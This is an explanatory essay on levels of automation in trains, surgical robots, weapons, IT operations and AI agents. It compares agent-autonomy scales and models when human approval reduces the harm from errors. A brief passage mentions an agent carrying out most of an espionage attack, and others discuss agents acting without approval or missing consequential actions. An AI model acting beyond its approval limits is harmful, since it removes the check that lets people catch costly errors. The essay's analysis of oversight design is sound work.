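Approving a weapon is also different from approving its attacks. According to a Defense Science Board report quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), a 2012 Pentagon directive required a much more rigorous review of lethal autonomous weapons but did not prohibit their development.

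### Computer operations

Faults in online services are hard to trace, and operators increasingly use software to find and sometimes fix them. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, grade such software from L0 to L4 by how much it will do without a new human decision. In one of their examples, the latest release of a payment service has a memory fault. The service slows down, shops retry their payments, and the extra traffic slows it further.

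At L0, software ranks the parts of the system most likely to be at fault. At L1, it summarises the evidence and recommends a remedy, such as returning to the previous release. At L2, it chooses its own queries to investigate the fault but has read-only access. At L3, it can prepare the return to the previous release and carry it out once an engineer approves. At L4, it can do so unprompted if the action is reversible and the engineers have approved that type of action in advance. The engineers then no longer approve each decision, as with a user who ticks "always allow".

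Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and graded them on what they did under evaluation, not on what their designers intended. Fourteen only advised, and six could investigate but not change anything. Two could make changes within tight limits, but neither had evidence from a controlled trial on a live service. RCACopilot, one of the 22, is at L1 because engineers take every action. It collects diagnostic data in a fixed sequence, and a language model then classifies and explains the incident.

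The table puts the five fields side by side.

| Field | Scale, from least to most automated | Where approval of each decision ends | A real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | GoA0 to GoA4 | GoA2 for driving between stops; GoA3 or GoA4 for departure | Docklands Light Railway: GoA3 |
| Surgical robots | Level 0 to Level 5 | Level 4, if a surgeon must approve the robot's plan at Level 3 | da Vinci: Level 1 |
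| Diagnostic software | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous I to III | Autonomous II | LumineticsCore: autonomous |
| Weapons | Person in, on or out of the loop | On the loop | Patriot in automatic operation: on the loop |
| Computer operations | L0 to L4 | L4 | RCACopilot: L1 |

Level 3 means different things for trains and computer operations. A Docklands train at GoA3 accelerates and brakes without anyone's approval, while software at L3 needs approval before it restarts a single server. Renumbering one of the scales would not fix this, because their steps remove different kinds of human involvement. Going from L3 to L4 removes an engineer's approval of each action, whereas going from GoA2 to GoA3 removes a driver who was watching the track but not approving the train's braking.

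### Why airlines dropped their levels

Some people who have tried to work with levels concluded that the scales don't work well even within their own fields. If they did, the mismatch between fields would matter little.

In 2013 a joint working group of the aviation industry and its American regulator, the FAA, reported on how airline crews use the systems that control an aircraft's path. Several airlines had at first defined levels of automation in their policies as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After training and flying with these definitions, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which displays steering guidance) and the flight management computer independently. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

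Four features that can each be on or off give up to 2⁴ = 16 combinations, though a real aircraft may not permit all of them. A ladder that adds one feature at each rung covers only five. Suppose one pilot uses the autopilot and works the throttle by hand, while another steers by hand and leaves speed to the automatic throttle. Neither aircraft is more automated than the other in any useful sense. Asiana flight 214 was in one of these mixed states before it crashed. Nothing was holding the plane's speed, and the crew would not have learned this from being told that they had gone "down a level".

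The same problem affects guidance on what pilots should do when the automation confuses them. Some airlines told crews to turn it all off and fly manually. The working group thought this might be too simple, since on some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic throttle on. A later committee, in FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-10*, repeated the group's criticism that airline policies had focused on the systems or on specified levels instead of treating automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

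The working group based its finding on interviews and other references, and did not say how many airlines it meant by "several". The finding is good evidence that rigid levels made poor instructions for pilots, but it doesn't show that airlines using levels had more accidents.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, presented two scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, which a technical group had been reviewing over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked him to confirm the point, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This was a single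 workshop, described by a critic who attended it, and PetroWiki still explains the levels to oil and gas engineers. But the people at the workshop had a practical reason to want the scale to work.

### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had gone further two years earlier. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) has a section called "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The board's task force had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions, and on plans that treated Sheridan's levels as stages of development for unmanned vehicles.

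The board's first main argument was that the levels were meant to describe the interaction between a person and a machine at a given moment, so they were never suitable as milestones for engineers. Its second was that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time. The division of work between person and computer can differ between functions and change during the mission. No single level would sensibly describe a drone that lands and follows a planned route by itself, waits for a person before it fires, and turns for home without human approval if it loses its radio link.

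The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how it works with its operator. It warned of brittle designs that need extra staff to make up for their shortcomings. In place of levels, it proposed a framework with three views: which functions the person and the computer perform at each rank of command, how that division changes over the course of a mission, and what trade-offs a design involves. The board believed the Pentagon was using too little automation, and partly blamed levels for feeding fears of machines without limits.

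### Kaber's defence

David Kaber, a human factors researcher who helped write the other scale that Chapman presented, defended levels in the position paper that Jamieson and Skraaning were answering. By their account, he accepted that experiments on levels had given conflicting results, but he found the models "handy" and thought them the best his field could offer designers. He wanted to keep them until there was a replacement, and he hoped that finer-grained levels would predict human performance better. He also cited SAE's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful, and described such a standard as a social construct.

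Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not very useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. They described the SAE scale as a simplification negotiated among interested parties. They said it had not yet proved itself in use, and that the airlines' scales had failed to do so. A later section covers their case against the experimental evidence.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of levels. One use is to predict how well people will perform with a given design, and the critics have the stronger case there. The other is to let people say briefly which arrangement they mean. SAE has issued two more editions since the one Kaber cited, and companies, regulators and journalists still use its terms, which is some evidence that they work as a vocabulary. The Defense Science Board itself wrote that Sheridan's scale was created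 to provide "a vocabulary for expressing the state of interaction at any given time".

The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) is an older example of levels being useful. It recommended high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred option, which corresponds to level 4 on the ten-level scale. The panel applied these levels only to the choice of decisions and actions, and it set the limit for each task instead of assigning one level to air traffic control as a whole.

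### Who decides what

Levels work best when applied to one function at a time. Some fields already use them this way or have replaced them with a list. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, an international technical report on medical equipment classifies systems by who generates an option, who selects it, who executes it and who monitors it. The six surgical levels simplify that scheme. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that hospitals report separately what a robot can do, what its software can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who approves high-risk actions. If a hospital reported only "Level 3", a patient would not know who approves those actions.

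For someone studying errors, it is useful to know whether a person can stop the machine before it performs each function. A person can stop the drone before it fires but not before it turns home, so averaging the two functions would be meaningless.

This approach has drawbacks. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest separate hierarchies for each stage or function, but they warn that researchers could end up describing many unique arrangements without learning anything general enough to help a designer. A list of functions can also be incomplete. The Office of Rail and Road points out that a train driver, simply by being there, notices damaged track, failing equipment and severe weather, and responds to how passengers behave. A railway that removes the driver has to find another way to do these things, and may not do so if everyone has forgotten that the driver did them.

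## How levels of automation map onto agency

A railway can list its functions because a train does much the same work every day. An AI agent may book a flight and then repair a database, so nobody could list all its functions in advance. Researchers have mostly gone back to using levels to describe how freely such agents act, and some have adapted theirs from SAE's. They disagree about what the levels should measure, partly because people in the field use four words loosely.

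### Automation, autonomy, agency and capability

The degree of *automation* is how much of a job a machine does. *Autonomy* is how far people allow a system to act without their involvement. *Agency* is a system's capacity to pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. *Capability* is how well a system can perform a task.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use two examples to distinguish autonomy from agency in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", reasoning that even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands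 and so does not govern itself. But a system can have autonomy in the sense of permission without governing itself, as long as nobody needs to be involved when it acts.

A thermostat has a lot of autonomy but hardly any agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which a thermostat meets. Liu and colleagues use a stricter checklist. A system with a goal, perception and action has minimal agency, and to be fully agentic it must also work in repeated cycles, adapt to feedback and have a defined stopping condition. An ordinary thermostat works in repeated cycles, but it never changes its rule in response to feedback and has no stopping condition, so it isn't fully agentic.

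A robotaxi does all the driving and chooses the lane, speed and route, but the passenger chooses the destination. SAE also allows for fleets in which software selects destinations. An empty taxi might then send itself to wait near a station, but it would still be serving a dispatcher's purposes. Whether a robotaxi is an agent depends on the definition. Of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, one requires only that a system act to meet its design objectives, which a robotaxi does. Another requires "its own agenda", which a robotaxi arguably lacks. But a human taxi driver doesn't choose the destination either, and is still considered to have agency.

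Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout page of a web shop keeps failing. The agent reads the code, forms a theory and proposes a command to test it, but it must wait for approval before running each command. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The programmer then turns off the approval setting and goes to lunch. The agent's capability and agency haven't changed, because it still has the same model, tools and computer, but its autonomy has increased, so a mistaken command that would have waited for approval now runs.

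| Case | Automation | Autonomy | Agency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | All of one small job | High | Minimal | Enough for that job |
| Robotaxi | All the driving, but not the choice of destination | High within its service area | Considerable | High, at driving only |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | All the work except approval | Low | High | High |
| The same agent running alone | All the work | High | High | High |

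### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role its user plays. They hold everything else fixed. The agent always has a model that can operate a computer through its screen, tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and a machine it shares with the user. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

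At L1 the user is an *operator*. She plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she asks, or completes a line of code. If it proposes an action of its own, it waits for her approval.

At L2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. They split the work, with the agent reading the reports while she analyses the data. She can take over the agent's share at any time, for instance if it starts inventing references.

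At L3 she is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks her which literature deserves a closer look. She can pause the agent, comment on its document and request changes, but she may be unable to edit the document or take control herself.

At L4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows her its plan without asking for feedback. It contacts her only when it is stuck, for example because it needs a password, or when it reaches an action that requires her consent. She can specify these actions beforehand.

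At L5 the user is an *observer*. She can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency, but she can't give it any other input.

The name "approver" is misleading because the user of an L4 agent doesn't approve most of its decisions. The coding agent that must ask before each command is hard to place on this scale, because it plans the whole repair as an L3 or L4 agent would, but needs consent for every action, as an L1 agent typically would. Feng and colleagues would rate its autonomy as low, since their example of high capability with low autonomy is an agent that must consult its user before each action. But a single number can't show both who plans and who authorises. Airlines had the same problem when they put the autopilot and the automatic throttle on one scale.

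L4 also relies on the agent to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. An agent that mistakes a permanent deletion for routine tidying will not ask for approval before deleting. SAE's remote assistance has a similar weakness, because the vehicle must recognise that it needs help.

### Is autonomy a design choice?

The essay's main claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The running example supports this, since the same agent with the same tools could work at any of the five levels. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes a similar view of research software. It grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, and warns that the levels alone do not measure intelligence or scientific merit.

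This claim is right about what an agent is permitted to do, but weaker about what it achieves. The L5 agent in the essay gets past every obstacle by trying new solutions or changing its approach, whereas a weak model with the same autonomy may fail with nobody watching. Capability therefore affects how much autonomy is worth granting, though it doesn't stop anybody from granting more.

If developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, other people may want proof of that choice. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body would then test the agent privately before issuing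 a certificate. They suggest the UK's AI Security Institute or the nonprofit evaluator METR for this role. The certificate would need renewing if the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a different environment.

Certificates could also help people who combine several agents. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of L5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make it hard to steer or debug.

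Measuring the level is the harder problem. SAE leaves this to the manufacturer, but Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, the testers repeat the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also offers advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

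This procedure makes the autonomy level depend on capability again. An agent that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks would miss the pass mark when working alone, so the test would place it below L5, even though nobody would stop its errors once it was in use. A certificate meant to limit autonomy should record what an agent does without permission, including what it does badly.

Liu and colleagues use the five levels in their risk rubric, which puts any L5 agent in the highest of three risk tiers, whatever its other scores. If the unsupervised calculator counts as L5, this cautious rule puts it in that tier too, treating autonomy as if it were the harm.

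### Grading the AI's role, or several things at once

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort the main autonomy scales by what they grade. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade the AI's role, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how much of the work the AI can do by itself. Lassiter and Bent add that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability.

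Morris and colleagues define six levels, from no AI (0) to AI as a tool (1), consultant (2), collaborator (3), expert (4) and agent (5). These names overlap confusingly with Feng's five user roles. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI at Morris's level 2 but to the user at Feng's L3.

In their account, greater capability "unlocks" a level of autonomy, making it possible without determining whether people use it. They thought full autonomy would probably require an AI that outperforms at least 99 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, and in 2023 they listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked. People can hand over a great deal of work to AI before then. Liu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a coding agent carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack by itself.

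Morris and colleagues also see good reasons to stay at a low level when a higher one is available. Even if SAE Level 5 cars were common, people would still need cars they drive themselves to learn to drive and to take a licence test. Both teams treat autonomy as something people choose, so their views are closer than Feng and colleagues suggest when they contrast their framework with earlier ones. Morris and colleagues add that capability limits which choices will work.

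*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) links levels of automation more closely to agency. Its levels rise as the user gives less input and developers write less of the code that directs the agent, and people give up more control at each higher level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid a single ladder. They score agency on four dimensions from 0 to 5:

- *autonomy*: how much the system can do without outside direction;
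- *efficacy*: how much it can change, and in what kind of environment;
- *goal complexity*: how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them;
- *generality*: how many kinds of task it can handle.

A Waymo car scores 4 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same measures when it has tools. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, also scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because the worst it can do is lose a game. Autonomy scores alone don't show this difference in efficacy.

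Efficacy also depends partly on human approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, physical, and "mediated" environments. In a mediated environment, the AI affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. Removing those people can therefore raise an agent's efficacy as well as its autonomy. The three categories leave out an agent that sends a bank transfer by itself, since the transfer is neither simulated nor physical and no person mediates it.

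Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as part of agency, so by their definition a coding agent gains agency when the programmer turns off the approval setting. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from agency, so by theirs the agent gains only autonomy. Separating the two is more useful for studying errors, because an experimenter can then change the approval rule while holding the agent constant.

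### From driving levels to agent levels

The table matches each SAE Level with its nearest equivalent on each of the three scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's, so their column follows the SAE Levels most closely. The other matches are approximate.

| SAE Level | Person's role in driving | Feng and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy only) |
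|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does all the driving | No equivalent | 0, no AI | 0 |
| 1 | Drives, with help on steering or speed | L1, operator | 1, tool | 1 |
| 2 | Watches the road and corrects the car | L2, collaborator | 2, consultant | 2 |
| 3 | Takes over when the car prompts | L4, approver | 4, expert | 3 |
| 4 | None within the domain | L5, observer; L4 if the car calls for remote help | 5, agent, within the domain | 4 |
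| 5 | None | L5, observer | 5, agent | 5 |

Feng's L3 and Morris's level 3 have no SAE counterpart because no SAE Level has a person and a car work out the driving in conversation. The match at SAE Level 2 is especially loose because a driver at that Level has to watch the road constantly, while a collaborator at Feng's L2 can work on her own share of the task. None of Feng's five roles is defined by constant watching.

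The comparison works best for software that stays within limits people have set. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) applies SAE's levels to computer systems in which an AI rewrites the code. For example, an agent might maintain the program that decides which data a server keeps in its fast memory. People decide what the server is for, much as a passenger chooses the destination, and they set how quickly it must respond and which rules it may never break. The agent may rewrite the program in any way within those limits, which Tan treats as the equivalent of an operational design domain.

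As a fallback, the server keeps an older version of the program that engineers have verified, and returns to it if the new one malfunctions. Tan compares this to a Level 4 car reaching a minimal risk condition. The outcome can then be no worse than running the old version, provided that the switch back works and the new version has not corrupted any stored data.

Tan would not call the car autonomous, because it follows a fixed driving program that it can't revise. On this view, the autonomy lies in the process that collects driving data from the fleet, produces a new program, tests it and sends it to the cars. This view concerns who may change the program and leaves open who may stop a particular action, since a robotaxi with a fixed program still brakes and turns without human approval.

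### Where the comparison fails

A general agent often has no fixed domain. If an assistant has a web browser, an email account and a bank card, its next task may be one that nobody tested, and it gets no signal as clear as a missing lane line when it reaches the limits of its ability. Tan considers recognizing those limits harder than doing the work, and points out that carmakers met the same difficulty at Level 3, where the car has to detect early enough that it needs a person. Developers can give the agent a fixed domain by confining it to one folder or website, but this makes it less useful.

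An agent may also have no obvious safe state in which to stop. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her trip from Wednesday to Thursday. If the agent cancels the Wednesday flight and then loses its connection before booking another, she is left without a ticket. A car that pulls onto the hard shoulder has usually at least stopped adding to the danger, whatever the purpose of the journey, but an agent's safe stopping point depends on the task and how far it has got. Designers could reduce the risk by having the agent book the new flight before cancelling the old one, or do its work on a copy. An off-switch alone doesn't help, and Feng and colleagues leave the design of the L5 off-switch as an open question.

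The last difference is in how steps depend on one another. A car's cameras capture the road many times a second, so if the car steers slightly too far left, the next images show the error and it can steer back. An agent's later steps often depend on its own earlier output. Lassiter and Bent describe test tasks of this kind, such as finding Mike's email address and then writing to him. If the agent finds the wrong Mike, it can write the message correctly and still send it to the wrong person.

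An agent's actions can also change the evidence it relies on. In the payment-service example from Zhao and colleagues, a restart may speed the service up for a while without removing the memory fault. An agent that restarts the service and then measures its speed may conclude that it has solved the problem and base its next decisions on that mistake.

### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. The arithmetic is easy to work through. Let *p* be the chance that one step succeeds and *n* the number of steps. If errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, then

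P(all steps succeed) = *p*ⁿ.

If each step is 99 per cent reliable and errors are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, so about two runs in five contain at least one error.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If an agent is 99 per cent reliable at every step, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent. It is 99 per cent if all the errors fall in the same few runs, perhaps because one request in a hundred is beyond the agent, and 50 per cent if every error falls in a different run. The figure of 61 per cent assumes independent errors, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast for any particular agent.

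The formula also counts only whether an error occurs, and ignores what the error does to later steps. At 99 per cent reliability, an agent makes on average half an error in 50 steps. If every step after an error inherits it, then step *k* is sound only if all of the first *k* steps succeeded, and the average number of unsound steps is

(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*²) + … + (1 − *p*⁵⁰) ≈ 11.

An average of half a mistake per run leads to about eleven steps that are either wrong or built on an earlier mistake. Early errors account for most of these steps because more steps follow them. Many tasks fall between these extremes, since a wrong step sometimes has no effect on later ones.

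### What checking and self-correction change

An agent can lower its error rate by noticing and repairing its errors. Suppose it checks each step before moving on, catches a share *s* of its errors, and repairs every one it catches. Its rate of uncorrected errors per step falls from 0.01 to 0.01(1 − *s*). The chance of completing 50 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 61 to 78 per cent if *s* is one half, and to 95 per cent if *s* is nine tenths.

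Checks can also do damage. An agent that reviews its work may "correct" a step that was right. If it spoils a share *f* of its correct steps this way, its error rate becomes

0.01(1 − *s*) + 0.99*f*.

With *s* at 90 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent, the error rate is 0.0109, slightly higher than with no checking, and the chance of a run without errors falls to 58 per cent. Because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, even a small tendency to wrongly change them can cancel the benefit of an excellent detector. The same applies to human reviewers. Feng and colleagues point out that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow.

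Another approach is to test the result and start again if it fails. With a perfect test after all 50 steps, the agent would need about 83 steps on average, including repeats, to complete a clean run. If it could test after every ten steps and repeat only the ten that failed, it would need about 55. Both figures assume that the agent can undo its steps. A coding agent working on a copy of a program usually can, but an agent can't take back an email it sent to the wrong person.

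The source of the check matters as much as its frequency. When an agent reviews its own work, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so *s* may be high for slips such as a mistyped file name and close to zero for a misread request. Tests that do not depend on the agent's reasoning are better at catching misread requests. Tan argues that computer systems have an advantage here, because engineers can often easily test new code against recorded workloads and fixed rules before using it. Booking a flight has no such test. If the traveller meant Thursday of next week and the agent understood this Thursday, every later step may fit the agent's plan, and the mistake will show up only when somebody compares the ticket with what she wanted.

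## The argument that one error costs more without approval

Suppose a software agent misreads a traveller's request and picks a flight on the wrong Thursday. If she sees the booking before the agent pays for it, she can correct the date for free. If she notices an hour after payment, she may owe a change fee, and if she notices at the airport, she may lose the whole fare. The agent's error rate is the same in each case, but the *loss per error*, the average harm that follows a machine's error, is higher when the agent pays without her approval.

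The argument that this loss is higher when no person approves each decision has four premises:

1. Without approval, the machine carries out its wrong outputs.
2. An approver would have stopped a fair share of those outputs.
3. Nobody can fully undo the harm afterwards.
4. The same error may repeat before anyone notices.

If all four hold, the loss per error rises when approval goes.

### What the premises contribute

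From level 7 upwards on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine by definition carries out its outputs, right or wrong, unless another safeguard intervenes, as ETCS does when a train's driving software goes too fast. This premise is therefore the least doubtful of the four. But a wrong action can still be harmless, such as driving over a sheet of plastic that the software misclassified as a shadow.

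The argument depends on whether the approver would have stopped the error, which is a question of fact. The nurse who confirmed two hundred dose changes without reading them would have stopped none, so removing her would not make any error more harmful. It also depends on which errors an approver stops, because one who catches nine harmless slips and misses the one overdose has a catch rate of 90 per cent but has prevented no harm.

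If people could undo all the harm without expense or effort, it would make no difference whether they stopped an error beforehand or reversed it later. The argument depends only on some harm remaining after the repair.

Let *L* be the harm from a wrong output that takes effect, *r* the share of that harm that people can undo later, and *c* the catch rate. Assume that the errors an approver catches would have done as much harm, on average, as the ones she misses. The loss per error is then (1 − *r*)*L* without approval and (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)*L* with it, so approval saves

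*c*(1 − *r*)*L*

per error. This is zero if the approver catches nothing or if people can undo everything. Otherwise it is positive, even if no error ever repeats.

Approval prevents more harm when an error repeats. Suppose a faulty rule would produce 100 wrong outputs before anyone noticed, and count them as one error because they share a cause. Without approval, all 100 take effect. Now add an approver who has an 85 per cent chance of catching each output, independently of the others, and who switches off the rule as soon as she catches one. On average, only about 0.18 wrong outputs get past her. But independence is an optimistic assumption, since someone who can't see what is wrong with the first output will probably pass the other 99. If she instead has an 85 per cent chance of recognising the error at the first output and otherwise never does, an average of 15 outputs get through. Approval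 then prevents 85 per cent of the harm, the same proportion as for an error that happens once, but the total harm it reduces is a hundred times larger.

Someone could instead count each wrong output as a separate error. Repetition would then increase the number of errors rather than the harm from each one, but the total harm would be the same.

### Why the total need not rise

The total expected loss is the number of decisions times the error rate times the loss per error. The argument concerns only the loss per error. If that rises fivefold while the error rate falls to a tenth and the number of decisions stays the same, the total halves.

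An organisation may wait for a more accurate machine before it removes the reviewer, so the two changes often happen together, although removing the reviewer does not by itself make the machine more accurate. Sometimes the reviewer was also causing errors by changing correct outputs. However, a machine that doesn't have to wait for approval can make many more decisions, so the total number of errors may rise even though each decision has become safer.

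Accident reports don't settle whether acting without approval raises or lowers the total harm from errors. In *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, Sheridan and Nadler (2006) reviewed 37 accidents and other failures in aviation, shipping, chemical plants, hospitals and elsewhere. The failures had happened at different levels of automation, and they concluded that "No one level guarantees system reliability or safety". Because the collection includes only failures, it can't show which level has the fewest failures per decision, but it does show that a low level of automation isn't enough to make a system safe.

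### A formula for expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the distinction as a formula. Let *F* be a failure of the system, which corresponds to an error here, *H* harm, *S* the size of the loss, and *A* the level of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected loss per decision is

E[loss] = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) × E[*S* | *H*].

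The expected loss is the chance of a failure, times the chance that a failure causes harm at the given level of automation, times the average loss when there is harm.

The derivation takes two steps. A decision either leads to harm or doesn't, so

E[loss] = P(*H*) × E[*S* | *H*] + P(no *H*) × 0.

The second term vanishes because there is no loss without harm. The chance of harm then splits in the same way, according to whether the system failed:

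P(*H*) = P(*F*) × P(*H* | *F*, *A*) + P(no *F*) × P(*H* | no *F*, *A*).

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only after a failure, so the second term is again zero. They also assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure, so they can write P(*F*) without *A*. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula.

P(*F*) is the error rate, and the product of the other two factors is the loss per error. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without any error by the car, as when a child runs out from behind a van and is hit. This omission does not affect a comparison of systems with and without approval, as long as approval would not have prevented the harm.

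Srivastava and Sah then show that if executing a failed output always causes harm, the middle factor equals the chance that the system executes one. A company can measure that chance by logging which outputs took effect, whereas it may take years to learn which ones hurt somebody. The assumption doesn't hold for the sheet of plastic, where the error took effect but did no harm. A company can allow for such cases by averaging the loss over all the errors that took effect, including the harmless ones.

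### A lender with and without reviewers

In their worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The software gets 3 per cent of them wrong, and each harm costs $50,000 on average in fines, legal fees and damage to the lender's reputation. When the software runs with hardly any oversight, 85 per cent of its errors take effect. When people review its decisions, 15 per cent do. The expected losses per decision are

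without review: 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275;

with review: 0.03 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $225.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a month | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that take effect | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss per error | $42,500 | $7,500 |
| Loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

The software makes 30 errors a month with or without review, but each error costs the lender nearly six times as much without review. Review prevents $1,050,000 of harm a month. Srivastava and Sah suppose that review costs $100,000 a month, or $100 per decision, which leaves the lender $950,000 a month better off.

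### Two break-even points

An unreviewed system could do as little harm as the reviewed one if it made fewer errors. Its error rate *p* would have to satisfy

*p* × $42,500 = $225,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.53 per cent. The error rate would have to fall by about 82 per cent, from 3 per cent. The $50,000 has no influence on this figure. It cancels out, because the required rate is 3 per cent × 0.15/0.85 however much each harm costs.

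It doesn't follow that a lender with such an accurate system should drop review. The calculation compares a better machine without reviewers to a worse machine with them, and the lender could have the better machine and the reviewers too. Review lowers the loss per error by $35,000, so at $100 per decision it pays for itself when

*p* × $35,000 > $100,

that is, when the error rate exceeds about 0.29 per cent. At 0.53 per cent, review still prevents $185 of harm for every $100 it costs.

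| Error rate | Harm per decision without review | Harm per decision with review | Harm plus $100 for review | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,275 | $225 | $325 | Review |
| 1% | $425 | $75 | $175 | Review |
| 0.53% | $225 | $40 | $140 | Review |
| 0.29% | $121 | $21 | $121 | Equal |
| 0.1% | $43 | $8 | $108 | No review |

A regulator who asks only whether the new system does less harm than the old one would be satisfied with any error rate below 0.53 per cent. But between 0.29 and 0.53 per cent, the lender would still be giving up a check that is worth more than it costs.

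Unlike the first break-even point, this one depends heavily on what an error costs. If each harm cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, review would pay for itself only above an error rate of 2.9 per cent. The break-even point also depends on how many errors reviewers miss. If they missed half instead of 15 per cent, it would double to 0.57 per cent.

The lender could also review only some decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple model of this for AI agents. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *k* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Errors spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked, so the harm grows by a factor of 1 + *βa*, where *β* measures how readily they spread. The average cost per action is then

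(1 − *a*)*k* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the policy with the lowest total cost is to review every action when the harm from a single action (*h*) exceeds the cost of checking it (*k*), and to review none when it doesn't. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can lower the total cost even when *h* is less than *k*. Total cost is lowest when the share of actions left unreviewed is (*k* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if this lies between 0 and 1. In one example, *h* is a third of *k*, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model assumes reviewers catch every error they look at, so it overstates the value of each review.

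### Weaknesses of the lending model

The figures in the lending example don't come from a real lender, and Srivastava and Sah call it "intentionally stylised". The 85 per cent catch rate is especially doubtful. In the reviewed case, people check only approvals above $10,000, so they never see smaller loans or applicants the software wrongly rejected. If a tenth of the errors are in decisions they don't check, the reviewers have to catch about 94 per cent of the rest to reach 85 per cent overall.

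The example's result does not depend on the level of automation, *A*, either. Srivastava and Sah define *A* as the highest of three scores, for who decides, how hard it is for a person to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. A system that decides alone scores 1 for who decides, and one that needs approval scores 0.5. A fully automated lender should therefore have *A* = 1, and a lender whose staff approve its loans should have at least 0.5, but the example uses 0.9 and 0.1. This does not affect the arithmetic, which uses only the 85 and 15 per cent, but nobody could work out those percentages from *A*.

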